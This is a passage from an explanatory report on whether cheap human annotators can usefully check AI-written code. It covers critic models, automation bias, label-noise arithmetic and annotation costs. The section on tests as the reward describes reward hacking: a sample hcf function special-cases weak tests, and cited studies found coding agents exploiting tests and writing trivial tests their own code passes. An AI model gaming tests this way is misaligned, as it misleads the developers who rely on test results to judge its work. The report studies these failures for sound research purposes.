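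To get programs with known errors, the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. One example starts from a correct function that makes a list of `n` empty lists.

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changed the second line to `return [[]] * n`. The result looks the same when printed, but it contains one list repeated `n` times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them. After each change, the contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the program three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once.

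Other contractors then reviewed the programs without AI help. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, even though the planting rule favoured bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, starting with the most important: the contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge (such as how a particular Python library works), and some bugs were hard to find. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one, so the first reason is not entirely about skill.

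Contractors compared four critiques of the same program and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not know who or what had written each critique, and they never rated their own.

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critique identify the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Problems missing | All problems covered |
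| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain an invented problem? | No | Yes |
| Is it concise? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

Contractors also had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced colleague rechecked a random sample, typically 14% of a contractor's tasks.

Raters agreed more about whether a critique caught a described bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks or invented problems. They only had to compare the critique with the bug's description to answer the first question, but had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the program to answer the others. Raters also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when the form named a bug. Without a named bug, they can be swayed by style, struggle to check obscure claims, and overlook a serious problem that every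 critique missed.

Better agreement probably helped training too. Critics trained only on comparisons of unaltered code performed much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings were the cause. This suggests that less skilled annotators are better suited to checking whether a critique mentions a known fault than to open-ended review. Someone who couldn't have found the fault in `n_lists` may well be able to tell whether a critique mentions it.

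### What CriticGPT added

In the assisted version of the review task, contractors started with a critique written by CriticGPT. They could keep, edit or delete CriticGPT's comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often.

Critiques written with CriticGPT's help were more complete than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more of both than those by people alone. On real ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had noticed, contractors preferred the assisted critique to the unaided one in 60.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

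But in 62.8% of comparisons, they also preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to those contractors wrote without help. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false claims.

In one published example, the task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the full path started with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name would pass. For example, `/safedir2/notes.txt` starts with the right text but is in the wrong folder. CriticGPT also flagged that the program opened files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing. A beginner could confirm the first comment by trying that path and reject the second by rereading the task, but many comments are harder to check. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes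 with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing bugs that the model invented.

All the programs used to evaluate critiques had a known bug, so the experiment couldn't measure how often assisted annotators would reject correct code. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a code-writing model on the assisted labels, so they didn't test their assumption that catching more bugs would produce a better model. They noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

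In a separate experiment that measured accuracy directly, the AI reviewer's help made no significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. A critique of each solution from an early version of the critic barely improved their choices. The researchers had to generate many programs per problem to find correct ones, and they suspect that a single critique was not enough to find the errors in such hard programs.

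The critic was more useful for choosing which old labels to recheck. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. Some of the difference may be because the critiques swayed the contractors, but an organiser could use the same method to choose which labels experts should recheck.

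### When people stop looking

The contractors tended to edit the list rather than add to it, and a trial with professional developers shows this habit more clearly. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The programs were in Java or Python and contained a total of 48 planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs. Developers started with no review, a review by GPT-4, or a complete list of the planted problems. The researchers had written the complete list but told participants that it was generated automatically.

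| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review | Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Median 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | Median 50% | 371 |
| Complete list | Usually 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them found hardly any more. Yet developers without the reviews found half of the problems. If people and GPT-4 had found problems independently, their combined results would have covered about 71%. Seeing GPT-4's list first seems to have prevented much of that gain. The reviews also saved no time, because developers had to check each comment against the code.

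GPT-4's review had an estimated effect of almost zero on the odds of finding a problem, but the study was too small to rule out a benefit or harm. The margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. Most of the planted problems affected how easy the code would be to maintain, not whether it worked.

An experiment on classifying bugs is harder to interpret. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) gave 100 wrong programs to ten people with a background in software engineering. Five worked alone, and five saw possible causes suggested by GPT-4. All ten chose the type of bug from a detailed list, and the researchers compared their choices with labels that experts had double-checked.

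| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 91.7% |
| People with GPT-4's suggestions | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 alone | 5.2% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the suggestions improved accuracy, but their figures show the opposite. They may have printed the first two figures in the wrong order, or the conclusion may be wrong, so the experiment is not good evidence that the suggestions either raised or lowered accuracy. The annotators did report that the suggestions made them faster. GPT-4 scored 5.2% because the categories were so fine, and it scored 35.7% on broader ones.

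During the main project, which classified 5,072 bugs, a small share of the annotators relied on GPT-4's suggested causes and stopped analysing the code. Dou and colleagues call this "lazy annotation". They responded by double-checking 10% of the labels and reminding annotators to analyse the errors themselves.

The more accurate the AI is, the less likely random checks are to expose an annotator who copies its verdicts. Suppose an annotator does this for 100 programs and the organiser rechecks ten of them. The organiser has an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong label if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but only a 26% chance if it is wrong 3% of the time. Known-answer questions with deliberately wrong advice would be a better test. Some should pair a correct program with a report of an invented bug, and others a faulty program with the AI's approval.

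People also follow bad advice in other kinds of work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the model had low confidence. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The suggestions clearly improved their accuracy when they were right, but not when they were wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers who could see the AI's judgement and reasoning did worse than unaided fact-checkers on the items that the AI got wrong.

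Some people have the opposite bias and distrust AI too much. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which 125 students and professionals chose between repairs for security flaws. Participants tended to abandon their first choice when they learned that a language model had written it, even if the repair was sound. The experiment didn't test reactions to AI advice, but an organiser still can't assume that warning annotators about AI errors will improve their judgement, because the warning could just make them reject more good advice.

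### How accurate current reviewers are

Current models leave few errors for people to find in short programs. The six reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the error and propose a repair. When they correctly rejected a program, their repair passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time. If 10 of 100 programs were wrong, these rates imply that the reviewer would reject about five correct programs and produce about nine working repairs. An annotator would have around 15 rejections to check, roughly a third of them mistaken.

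The AI reviewers miss much more when the code has already passed tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the whole project and run code. The researchers varied a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

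| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes approved (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.04 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

The best setting caught only 55% of the wrong changes. When the reviewers rejected a wrong change, they usually named the defect that the stronger test had found, so the critique would usually have pointed an annotator to a real problem.

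The true detection rate could be higher, because some of the approvals may have been correct. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. That judgement is also uncertain, because it came from Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on a larger benchmark of 1,000 changes to open-source projects, using bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in the year, did so in 47.7%. Performance fell sharply on two private repositories at one large company, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The benchmark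 doesn't measure false alarms, because a comment about something other than the known bug could still be right.

### What a non-expert could still add

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but this isn't the result of a trial. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the change went into the project, and people discovered the other half later. The AI reviewer found 64.2% of the later half, so the combined figure is

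$$50\% + 50\% \times 64.2\% = 82.1\%$$

The people in this calculation were the projects' own reviewers. The calculation also assumes that they would find the same bugs after seeing the AI's comments, which Tufano and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt.

If an annotator has the final say, the team can easily do worse than the AI alone. Suppose the AI's verdict is right with probability $a$, and the annotator overrules a share $w$ of its wrong verdicts and a share $c$ of its right ones. The annotator improves the result only if

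$$\frac{w}{c} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Assuming half of the short programs were wrong, the AI reviewers were right about 98% of the time. To match their accuracy, an annotator who could overrule them would have to be about 40 times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. On the Django changes, Opus 5.5 at high effort was right in 63 of 90 cases, so the annotator would only have to be 2.3 times as likely.

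The participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* declined 39% of wrong suggestions and 23% of right ones, a ratio of 1.7. At that ratio, people would improve on an AI reviewer's accuracy only if it was right less than 63% of the time. Their questions were different and unusually hard for the model, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, the Django changes would also be very hard for a beginner to judge, so the AI probably needs the most help in the cases where a non-expert can help least.

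People can do better when they can check one requirement at a time or know something the model doesn't. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal cases against a list of requirements. They were less accurate than the AI when they worked alone, but with its help they were at least as accurate as it was on most requirements. They followed some wrong advice but caught most of the AI's mistakes.

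Subject knowledge could play a similar role in code review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small functions with planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. When the code broke a convention of its field, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, when passing either should have been enough. An aircraft mechanic who had never programmed could catch that error from a plain-language description of the rule. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

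A non-expert who notices a failure can also help the AI find the cause. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find and fix 4,068 known bugs in 100 software projects. The best agent fixed 4.7% of them without hints. The researchers also gave this agent different kinds of information on 20 of the projects.

| Information given to the agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% |
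| The files and the line ranges to change | 19.2% |
| The original reports of what went wrong | 75.3% |

A description of the failure therefore helped the agent far more than the location of the fault did. The difference would probably be smaller for short programs, which have much less code to search. But the result suggests asking non-experts to describe what the program did wrong, which they are better at, and having the AI find the faulty line.

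Another option is to give people only the programs that the AI is unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, unaided fact-checkers were right 69.3% of the time on items where the AI had low confidence, compared with 60% for the AI. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes and people know something useful about the items they are given, and neither is certain for code.

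### Before or after the annotator's own verdict

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own comments, but they did not test this. This order should preserve more of what people find independently, and it lets the organiser see how many errors they find without help. However, annotators have to review every program in full, including those with errors the AI would have found in seconds, and they may defend a verdict once they have committed to it.

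Developers may prefer to see the AI's advice first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at a Swedish company, one that showed an AI review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the first tool, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study did not measure how many errors they found. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower.

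Annotators should record their own verdict before seeing the AI's review if their job is to find errors that the AI misses. If their job is to remove the AI's false alarms, they need to see its claims, and reviewing the code unaided first would mostly waste their effort.

### A claim or a test

Removing false alarms is worthwhile only if annotators can check the claims cheaply. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's later code reviewer weighs this cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is right, $S$ the benefit of a correct comment, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if

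$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose a correct comment is worth 20 minutes of work and a false alarm wastes 10, not counting the time spent checking the comment. If an experienced programmer can check the comment in 2 minutes, it is worth showing when it is at least 40% likely to be right. For a beginner who needs 11 minutes, the threshold is 70%. The same AI reviewer may therefore need a stricter setting for non-experts, even though it will then report fewer real bugs.

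A runnable test can make an AI reviewer's claim easier to check. For the altered `n_lists` function, the AI could claim that the program "creates multiple references to the same list", which many beginners wouldn't understand. Or it could supply this test.

```
x = n_lists(2)
x[0].append(1)
print(x)
```

The program prints `[[1], [1]]`. An annotator only has to decide whether adding an item to the first list should also change the second. This is much like approving or rejecting an output, which worked well in Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment. Software can also run the test first and discard the comment if the predicted failure doesn't happen, which removes some of the invented bugs before annotators see them.

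No experiment seems to have compared giving annotators an AI reviewer's claims with giving them tests they can run. Trębacz and colleagues provide indirect support for tests. They found that an AI reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole project and run code. But an organiser should ask for the test explicitly, because the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' benchmark ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do. Readers in Ferdowsi and colleagues' study made a similar mistake. Running the code on the right input would expose the error in both cases.

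A test can still check for the wrong behaviour. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their labels, they found seven changes that had failed only because a test required a detail nobody had asked for, such as the name of a helper function. The form should ask whether the task requires the result that the test checks for, with "the task doesn't specify" as a possible answer. Some real problems, such as code that fails only when two processes run at once, are also hard to show in a short test. For those, the annotator has only the AI's claim to go on, so an organiser would do better to send the program to an expert.

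## When is cheap human feedback worth its cost in training a code model?

Cheap annotators are worth paying for when they make mistakes independently and charge little enough that the developer can buy extra labels to make up for those mistakes. Extra labels don't help with a mistake that all the annotators share. When an automatic test can determine whether a program works, the developer seldom needs to pay people to judge it.

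### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Suppose a developer wants to know whether programs with helper functions work more often than programs without them. Perfect annotators would approve 60% of the programs with helper functions and 50% of the others. Annotators who flip 30% of their verdicts at random would approve 54% and 50%. They would still approve programs with helper functions more often, but the difference would shrink from 10 percentage points to 4.

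In general, if labels flip at random with probability $e$, every such difference shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. The random variation in an average of $n$ labels falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of labels the developer needs grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Error rate | Labels needed to replace one perfect label | Highest price worth paying, relative to an annotator with 10% errors |
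|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 100% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 56% |
| 30% | 6.3 | 25% |
| 40% | 25 | 6% |
| 45% | 100 | 1.6% |

An annotator with a 30% error rate is therefore worth hiring only if their labels cost less than a quarter as much as those of an annotator with a 10% error rate. A beginner who earns a quarter of an expert's hourly rate but takes twice as long costs half as much per label, which is too expensive at these error rates.

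False approvals and false alarms are rarely equally common, so with a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the factor becomes $d-f$ instead of $1-2e$. An annotator who approves everything has $d=f=0$ and provides no information.

Collecting more labels doesn't reduce the error from mistakes that annotators share. Suppose tidy comments mislead annotators into overstating the success rate of well-commented programs by 5 percentage points. With 100 labels, random variation is also about 5 points. With 10,000 labels, random variation falls to about half a point, but the overstatement is still 5 points.

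Training then makes matters worse, because it pushes the code model towards outputs that the reward model overrates. McAleese and colleagues warn that strong optimisation could produce dangerous models if it exploits systematic flaws in human judgement.

Comments can mislead automatic judges of code. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained small models on code without comments to pick the better of two programs. When they left the comments in the test programs, one model's accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. The researchers suspect the cause is faulty code with good-looking comments.

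An organiser can check for shared mistakes before buying labels in bulk by including both tidy-looking and messy-looking wrong programs among the known-answer questions. If annotators approve far more of the tidy ones, the formula above no longer applies, and the organiser has to change the task or the annotators. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the error rate of the ten students rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model learned to pass simple tests. If their mistakes had been random, a developer could have compensated by buying about 19 times as many labels. But many of the students were running similar tests, so much of that money would have been spent on labels that repeated the same mistakes.

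### What a label costs

Advertised pay gives a rough idea of what coding annotators cost. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* listed 350 open roles on 5 December 2026, with median pay of $60 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $140. The job board earns commission on some sign-ups, and annotators may earn less than the advertised rate. A developer who hires through a platform also pays the platform's margin.

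Pay for generalists is harder to estimate. The same board's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 for all kinds of AI training work, but that includes highly paid specialists. For example, a civil rights attorney could earn $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025) gives $15 for entry-level annotators, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a recruitment company's blog.

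If $15 and $60 are about right, a beginner costs a quarter as much per hour as a typical coding annotator. That is exactly the break-even price for someone with a 30% error rate compared with someone with a 10% rate, if they work at the same speed. The choice of platform could matter just as much. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared platforms' advertised pay for similar jobs available in the US, and the highest-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the lowest-paying one. The comparison doesn't measure whether better-paid people do better work.

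Time per item varies even more than pay. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had three developers judge each pair of programs, at an average of 7.8 minutes each. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) employed three full-time professionals to check an AI judge's verdicts on coding agents' work, and they averaged one task an hour. The costs below assume $60 an hour where the researchers didn't report pay.

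| What the developer gets | Who did the work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer about one passage of a faulty method | Screened Mechanical Turk workers | 6 minutes | $1.19, as paid |
| A choice between two programs | Three developers | 23 minutes in total | About $23 |
| A written comment and a repair | Annotators from Surge AI, a labelling company | 27 minutes | $23, as paid |
| A critique of a program | OpenAI's contractors | 50 minutes | About $50 |
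| A check of a verdict on an agent's work | Professionals | 1 hour | About $60 |

Each Mechanical Turk answer was cheap, but locating a fault took many of them. Adriano and van der Hoek paid $1 per answer and $1 for the entry test, and spent $3,077 in total, or $385 for each of the eight faults. That total is exactly $1 for each of the 2,580 answers plus $1 for each of the 497 people who completed a task, so it seems to leave out Amazon's fee and any payment to the 1,201 other people who took the test. Workers averaged 367 seconds per answer, so they earned just under $10 an hour.

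$385 would buy more than six hours of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. The methods averaged 26 lines and came with a failing test, so a competent programmer would almost certainly have found most of the faults for less.

Most of the expense came from asking 20 people each question. The paper reports how many faults the top-two rule would have located after fewer answers had come in. The costs here are calculated from the paper's counts of answers and workers.

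| Answers per question | Faults located | Lines left to read | Cost per located fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 37 | $23 |
| 2 | 8 of 8 | 73 | $41 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 42 | $69 |
| 10 | 8 of 8 | 43 | $197 |
| 20 | 8 of 8 | 43 | $385 |

Collecting one answer per question found nearly as many faults as collecting 20, at about a sixteenth of the cost per fault. The number found varied between seven and eight with fewer than ten answers per question, and stayed at eight from ten onward. The table can't settle how many answers to buy, because it covers only eight faults and the researchers chose their rule after seeing the results. But it suggests starting with one or two answers and paying for more only where they are needed.

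Models are now the cheapest annotators. In Liu, Nguyen and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three developers picked the working program 84.9% of the time, at a cost of $6.10 per pair on California's minimum wage. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 68.9% of the time, for about six cents per pair. By the formula for random mistakes, the model is worth using if it costs less than 29% of what the developers cost, and it cost about 1%. But a model is likely to make the same mistake every time it sees the same kind of program, so buying more of its labels may not help.

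The accuracy gap has probably closed since then, at least for short programs, because the AI reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* were correct about 98% of the time. Models were already better than the developers at judging security in 2024. The developers called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, although an automatic scanner had found a weakness in one program of each pair. Several models chose the safer program at least 98% of the time. None of the developers reported low confidence in their security judgements, so an organiser couldn't have used their confidence to find the bad labels.

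### Better labels or more labels

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* provides the clearest evidence that human feedback can improve a code model. The researchers started with Python exercises that the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen had failed in all 30 attempts. For each exercise, an annotator chose a wrong program that looked easy to repair, wrote what was wrong and how to fix it, and made the smallest repair that passed the tests.

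The researchers then trained a copy of CodeGen to turn such comments into repairs. They gave this copy the human comments on further exercises and kept one repair for each exercise where at least one passed the tests. They trained the original model on the resulting 78 programs.

| Training data | Exercises solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
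| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Model repairs guided by human comments | 36% |
| Comments and repairs both written by InstructGPT | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

The 195 comments and repairs that the researchers accepted cost about $4,500 in total, so a gain of ten points was cheap. The line marks from Wong and Tan's students were followed by an average gain of under 0.2 points. The two studies used different models and methods, so the difference can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

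More feedback from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, did not make up for its lower quality than human feedback. Even with InstructGPT comments on up to 200 exercises, the trained model did worse than the one trained with human comments. In a sample of 50 InstructGPT comments on incorrect programs, 14% contained no correction and 8% were irrelevant. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's.

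This comparison is out of date. The researchers predicted that the gap would narrow as models improved, and current AI reviewers are far better than InstructGPT. The comparison also changed both who wrote the comments and who wrote the repairs. The test had only 100 exercises, so the gap between human repairs and guided model repairs was about three exercises.

The study is also better evidence that good feedback helps than that cheap feedback does. The annotators could repair Python code and earned about $51 an hour. The researchers checked each comment by hand and dropped samples whose repaired code failed a test, so few human mistakes could have reached the final training data.

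A larger study of reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), suggests that annotators' working conditions matter a great deal. The same annotators checked preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, some about code, working in three different ways on similar sets of pairs.

| What the annotators could use | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No human checking | 71.0 |
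| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model-written guide to what matters in each case | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, which could run code | 74.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points without any aids is too small to trust, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the checking. The gain of 3.2 points with all the aids is much less likely to be noise. Annotators presumably took longer when they had to look things up and run code, so each label cost more, but a label made without the aids may have been worth almost nothing.

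Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, but a model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the previous best open reward model. People did a small part of the checking, and language models did the rest, using the human labels as examples. The reward models were scored on how well they predict good answers, which doesn't show how much a code model trained with them would improve.

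### Sending only the hard items to people

If a model can label the easy items, a developer can spend the human budget on the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find the items where human labels are most useful. GPT-4o first chose the better answer in every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. They then calculated, for each pair,

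$$\Delta = r(\text{answer that GPT-4o chose}) - r(\text{answer that it rejected})$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means GPT-4o's choice fits the pattern in the rest of its labels, so the method keeps the label. A strongly negative $\Delta$ means the choice contradicts that pattern, so the method reverses the label without human review. People judge the pairs just above the strongly negative range, where the reward model's prediction is less certain. Their labels count several times in the next round of training, and the process repeats.

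When people labelled 6% of the pairs in a set of chatbot conversations, the reward model agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone. Repeating the process for five rounds without any human labels barely helped. The researchers also trained chatbots on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the chatbots' answers with those of the starting model.

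| Labels used to train the chatbot | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% |
| All human | 55.7% |

The selected labels improved results far more than the same number of random ones. Their advantage over all-human labels is smaller and may be partly luck, although Xu and colleagues argue that their method also filters out noisy human labels.

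The savings for code could be large. Human critiques of 1,000 programs would cost $50,000 if each took 50 minutes at $60 an hour. Critiques of 70 programs would cost $3,500, and an AI review of all 1,000 at 12 cents each would add $120.

But *RLTHF* did not test code, and it took its human labels from the same existing datasets that served as the answer key, so those labels were in effect always right. With programs, the items that confuse a model often confuse a beginner too. Sending them to an annotator who is right half the time would add noise and count it several times over, so the hard items should usually go to experts.

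An AI reviewer can also approve wrong code. At its best setting, the reviewer in Shen and colleagues' study approved 25 of 55 wrong changes to Django. If a developer sends only the rejected changes to people, nobody will check those 25. Sending experts a small random sample of the approved changes as well would at least show how many errors the reviewer misses.

### Tests as the reward

Software can grade much of the code that models write during training, so no person needs to. The model writes several programs for a task, software runs each one against a set of unit tests, and the programs that pass receive the reward. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe this as a common kind of rule-based reward. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature from 凤凰网, explains that software was an exception when other uses of AI seemed likely to stall, because models could check whether code worked and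 learn by trial and error. For most other work, AI companies now pay professionals to write down what a good result looks like.

Tests are cheap because a developer can reuse them. If an expert paid $60 an hour spends one hour writing tests for a task, and the model attempts that task 1,000 times during training, the tests cost six cents per program. A ten-minute human review at the same rate would cost $10 per program, or $10,000 for all 1,000.

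The danger is that training rewards any program that passes its tests, however it does so. Suppose the only tests for the highest-common-factor function are that `hcf(12, 8)` returns 4 and `hcf(7, 0)` returns 7. This program passes both.

```
def hcf(a, b):
    return 4 if b else a
```

The program returns 4 whenever b is not zero, so `hcf(9, 6)` gives 4 instead of 3. A model that happens to write this program gets the same reward as one that writes Euclid's method, and training makes the shortcut more likely. A third test would expose the error, but the model could learn a special case for that test too. Comparing the program's results with a trusted solution on many random inputs is much harder to cheat.

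Weak tests are common. Guan and colleagues cite an audit by OpenAI that found flaws in nearly 60% of the tests it examined from SWE-bench Verified. They also cite research in which gaps in tests let through up to 28.4% of incorrect repairs. In their own experiment, agents had to set up a project, fix a problem and write tests for the fix. An AI judge scored the fixes by running them and by reading them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixes earned 90% of the available points when run but only 61% when read. Guan and colleagues attribute such differences in score to submissions that exploit the tests. They also found that models often wrote trivial tests that their own code was sure to pass.

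Tests can also be too strict. Guan and colleagues sorted 3,267 cases where their AI judge disagreed with the usual automatic scoring. The scoring had rejected acceptable solutions in 36% of these cases, malfunctioned in 33%, and accepted poor solutions in 27%. These are shares of the disagreements, so they don't show how often tests are wrong overall. Professionals who examined 371 disagreements agreed with the AI judge in 98.6% of them. They could see its reasoning, which may have swayed them, but the result suggests that tests need checking as much as programs do.

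The AI judge also needed the official solution. When the researchers removed it, the scores the judge gave for reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points. An AI judge that seems strict with an answer key may therefore be far too generous on new tasks, which don't have one.

A flaw in a test works like a shared mistake, because the test gives the same wrong result on every program the flaw affects. An hour spent improving a test is therefore more valuable than an hour spent judging one program. Employers seem to want such work. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* advertises for people to grade coding agents' work for failures such as missed edge cases and weak tests.

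### Judgements that tests leave to people

A test can check only what somebody thought to write down, which leaves at least four kinds of judgement for people.

Unclear intent is probably the most common cause of failure, since gaps in the task description led to more than a third of the failures in Yuan and colleagues' collection. The person who asked for the program can settle what it should do, but a hired annotator can only guess, so the form should let annotators report that the task is unclear. These reports are useful even from annotators who can't read code, because the developer can fix the description and the tests before using them for training.

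Finding a missing requirement takes knowledge of the subject, as in the lease and aircraft-maintenance programs. People with that knowledge may cost more than programmers, but they need to state each requirement only once, and a programmer can then turn it into a test.

Non-experts' feedback is most useful on usability. If an annotator can't find a button on a website meant for ordinary people, that is a real problem, and an experienced programmer might miss it. The annotators should resemble the intended users, and they can judge the running program without seeing any code.

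Readability is different because the intended readers are other programmers. Beginners' views matter if beginners will maintain the code, but otherwise they may mistake unfamiliar code for bad code. Even programmers often disagree about overall quality. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues collected three developers' preferences for pairs of programs from 309 tasks, and ended up with 145 pairs without conflicting preferences. Ties account for some of the loss. The best model agreed with the developers on 72% of the remaining pairs. Anyone who wants labels for taste should therefore expect to discard many of them, or decide whose taste the model should follow.

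### Crowds or experts

The best evidence for using cheaper annotators is that the value of annotation can depend heavily on the conditions people work under. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment, the same people's contribution rose from almost nothing to 3.2 points once they had better information and tools. On Mechanical Turk, a single answer per question was enough to locate seven of eight faults. Neither study shows that beginners can replace experts. The Mechanical Turk workers had passed a programming test and knew that each method was faulty, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* did not compare annotators of different skill levels.

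The best evidence for using experts is that a small amount of careful feedback can improve a model considerably, as 195 comments and repairs did for CodeGen. Experts can also be very consistent. A second researcher rechecked 48 of the professionals' judgements in *SWE-Cycle* without seeing the first verdict, and only one was wrong. But that level of care is expensive. At one task an hour and $60 an hour, the project's 946 judgements would have cost nearly $57,000.

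*ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared expert and student feedback more directly, but with simulated people. A language model played a student or a teacher and commented while other models solved programming-competition problems.

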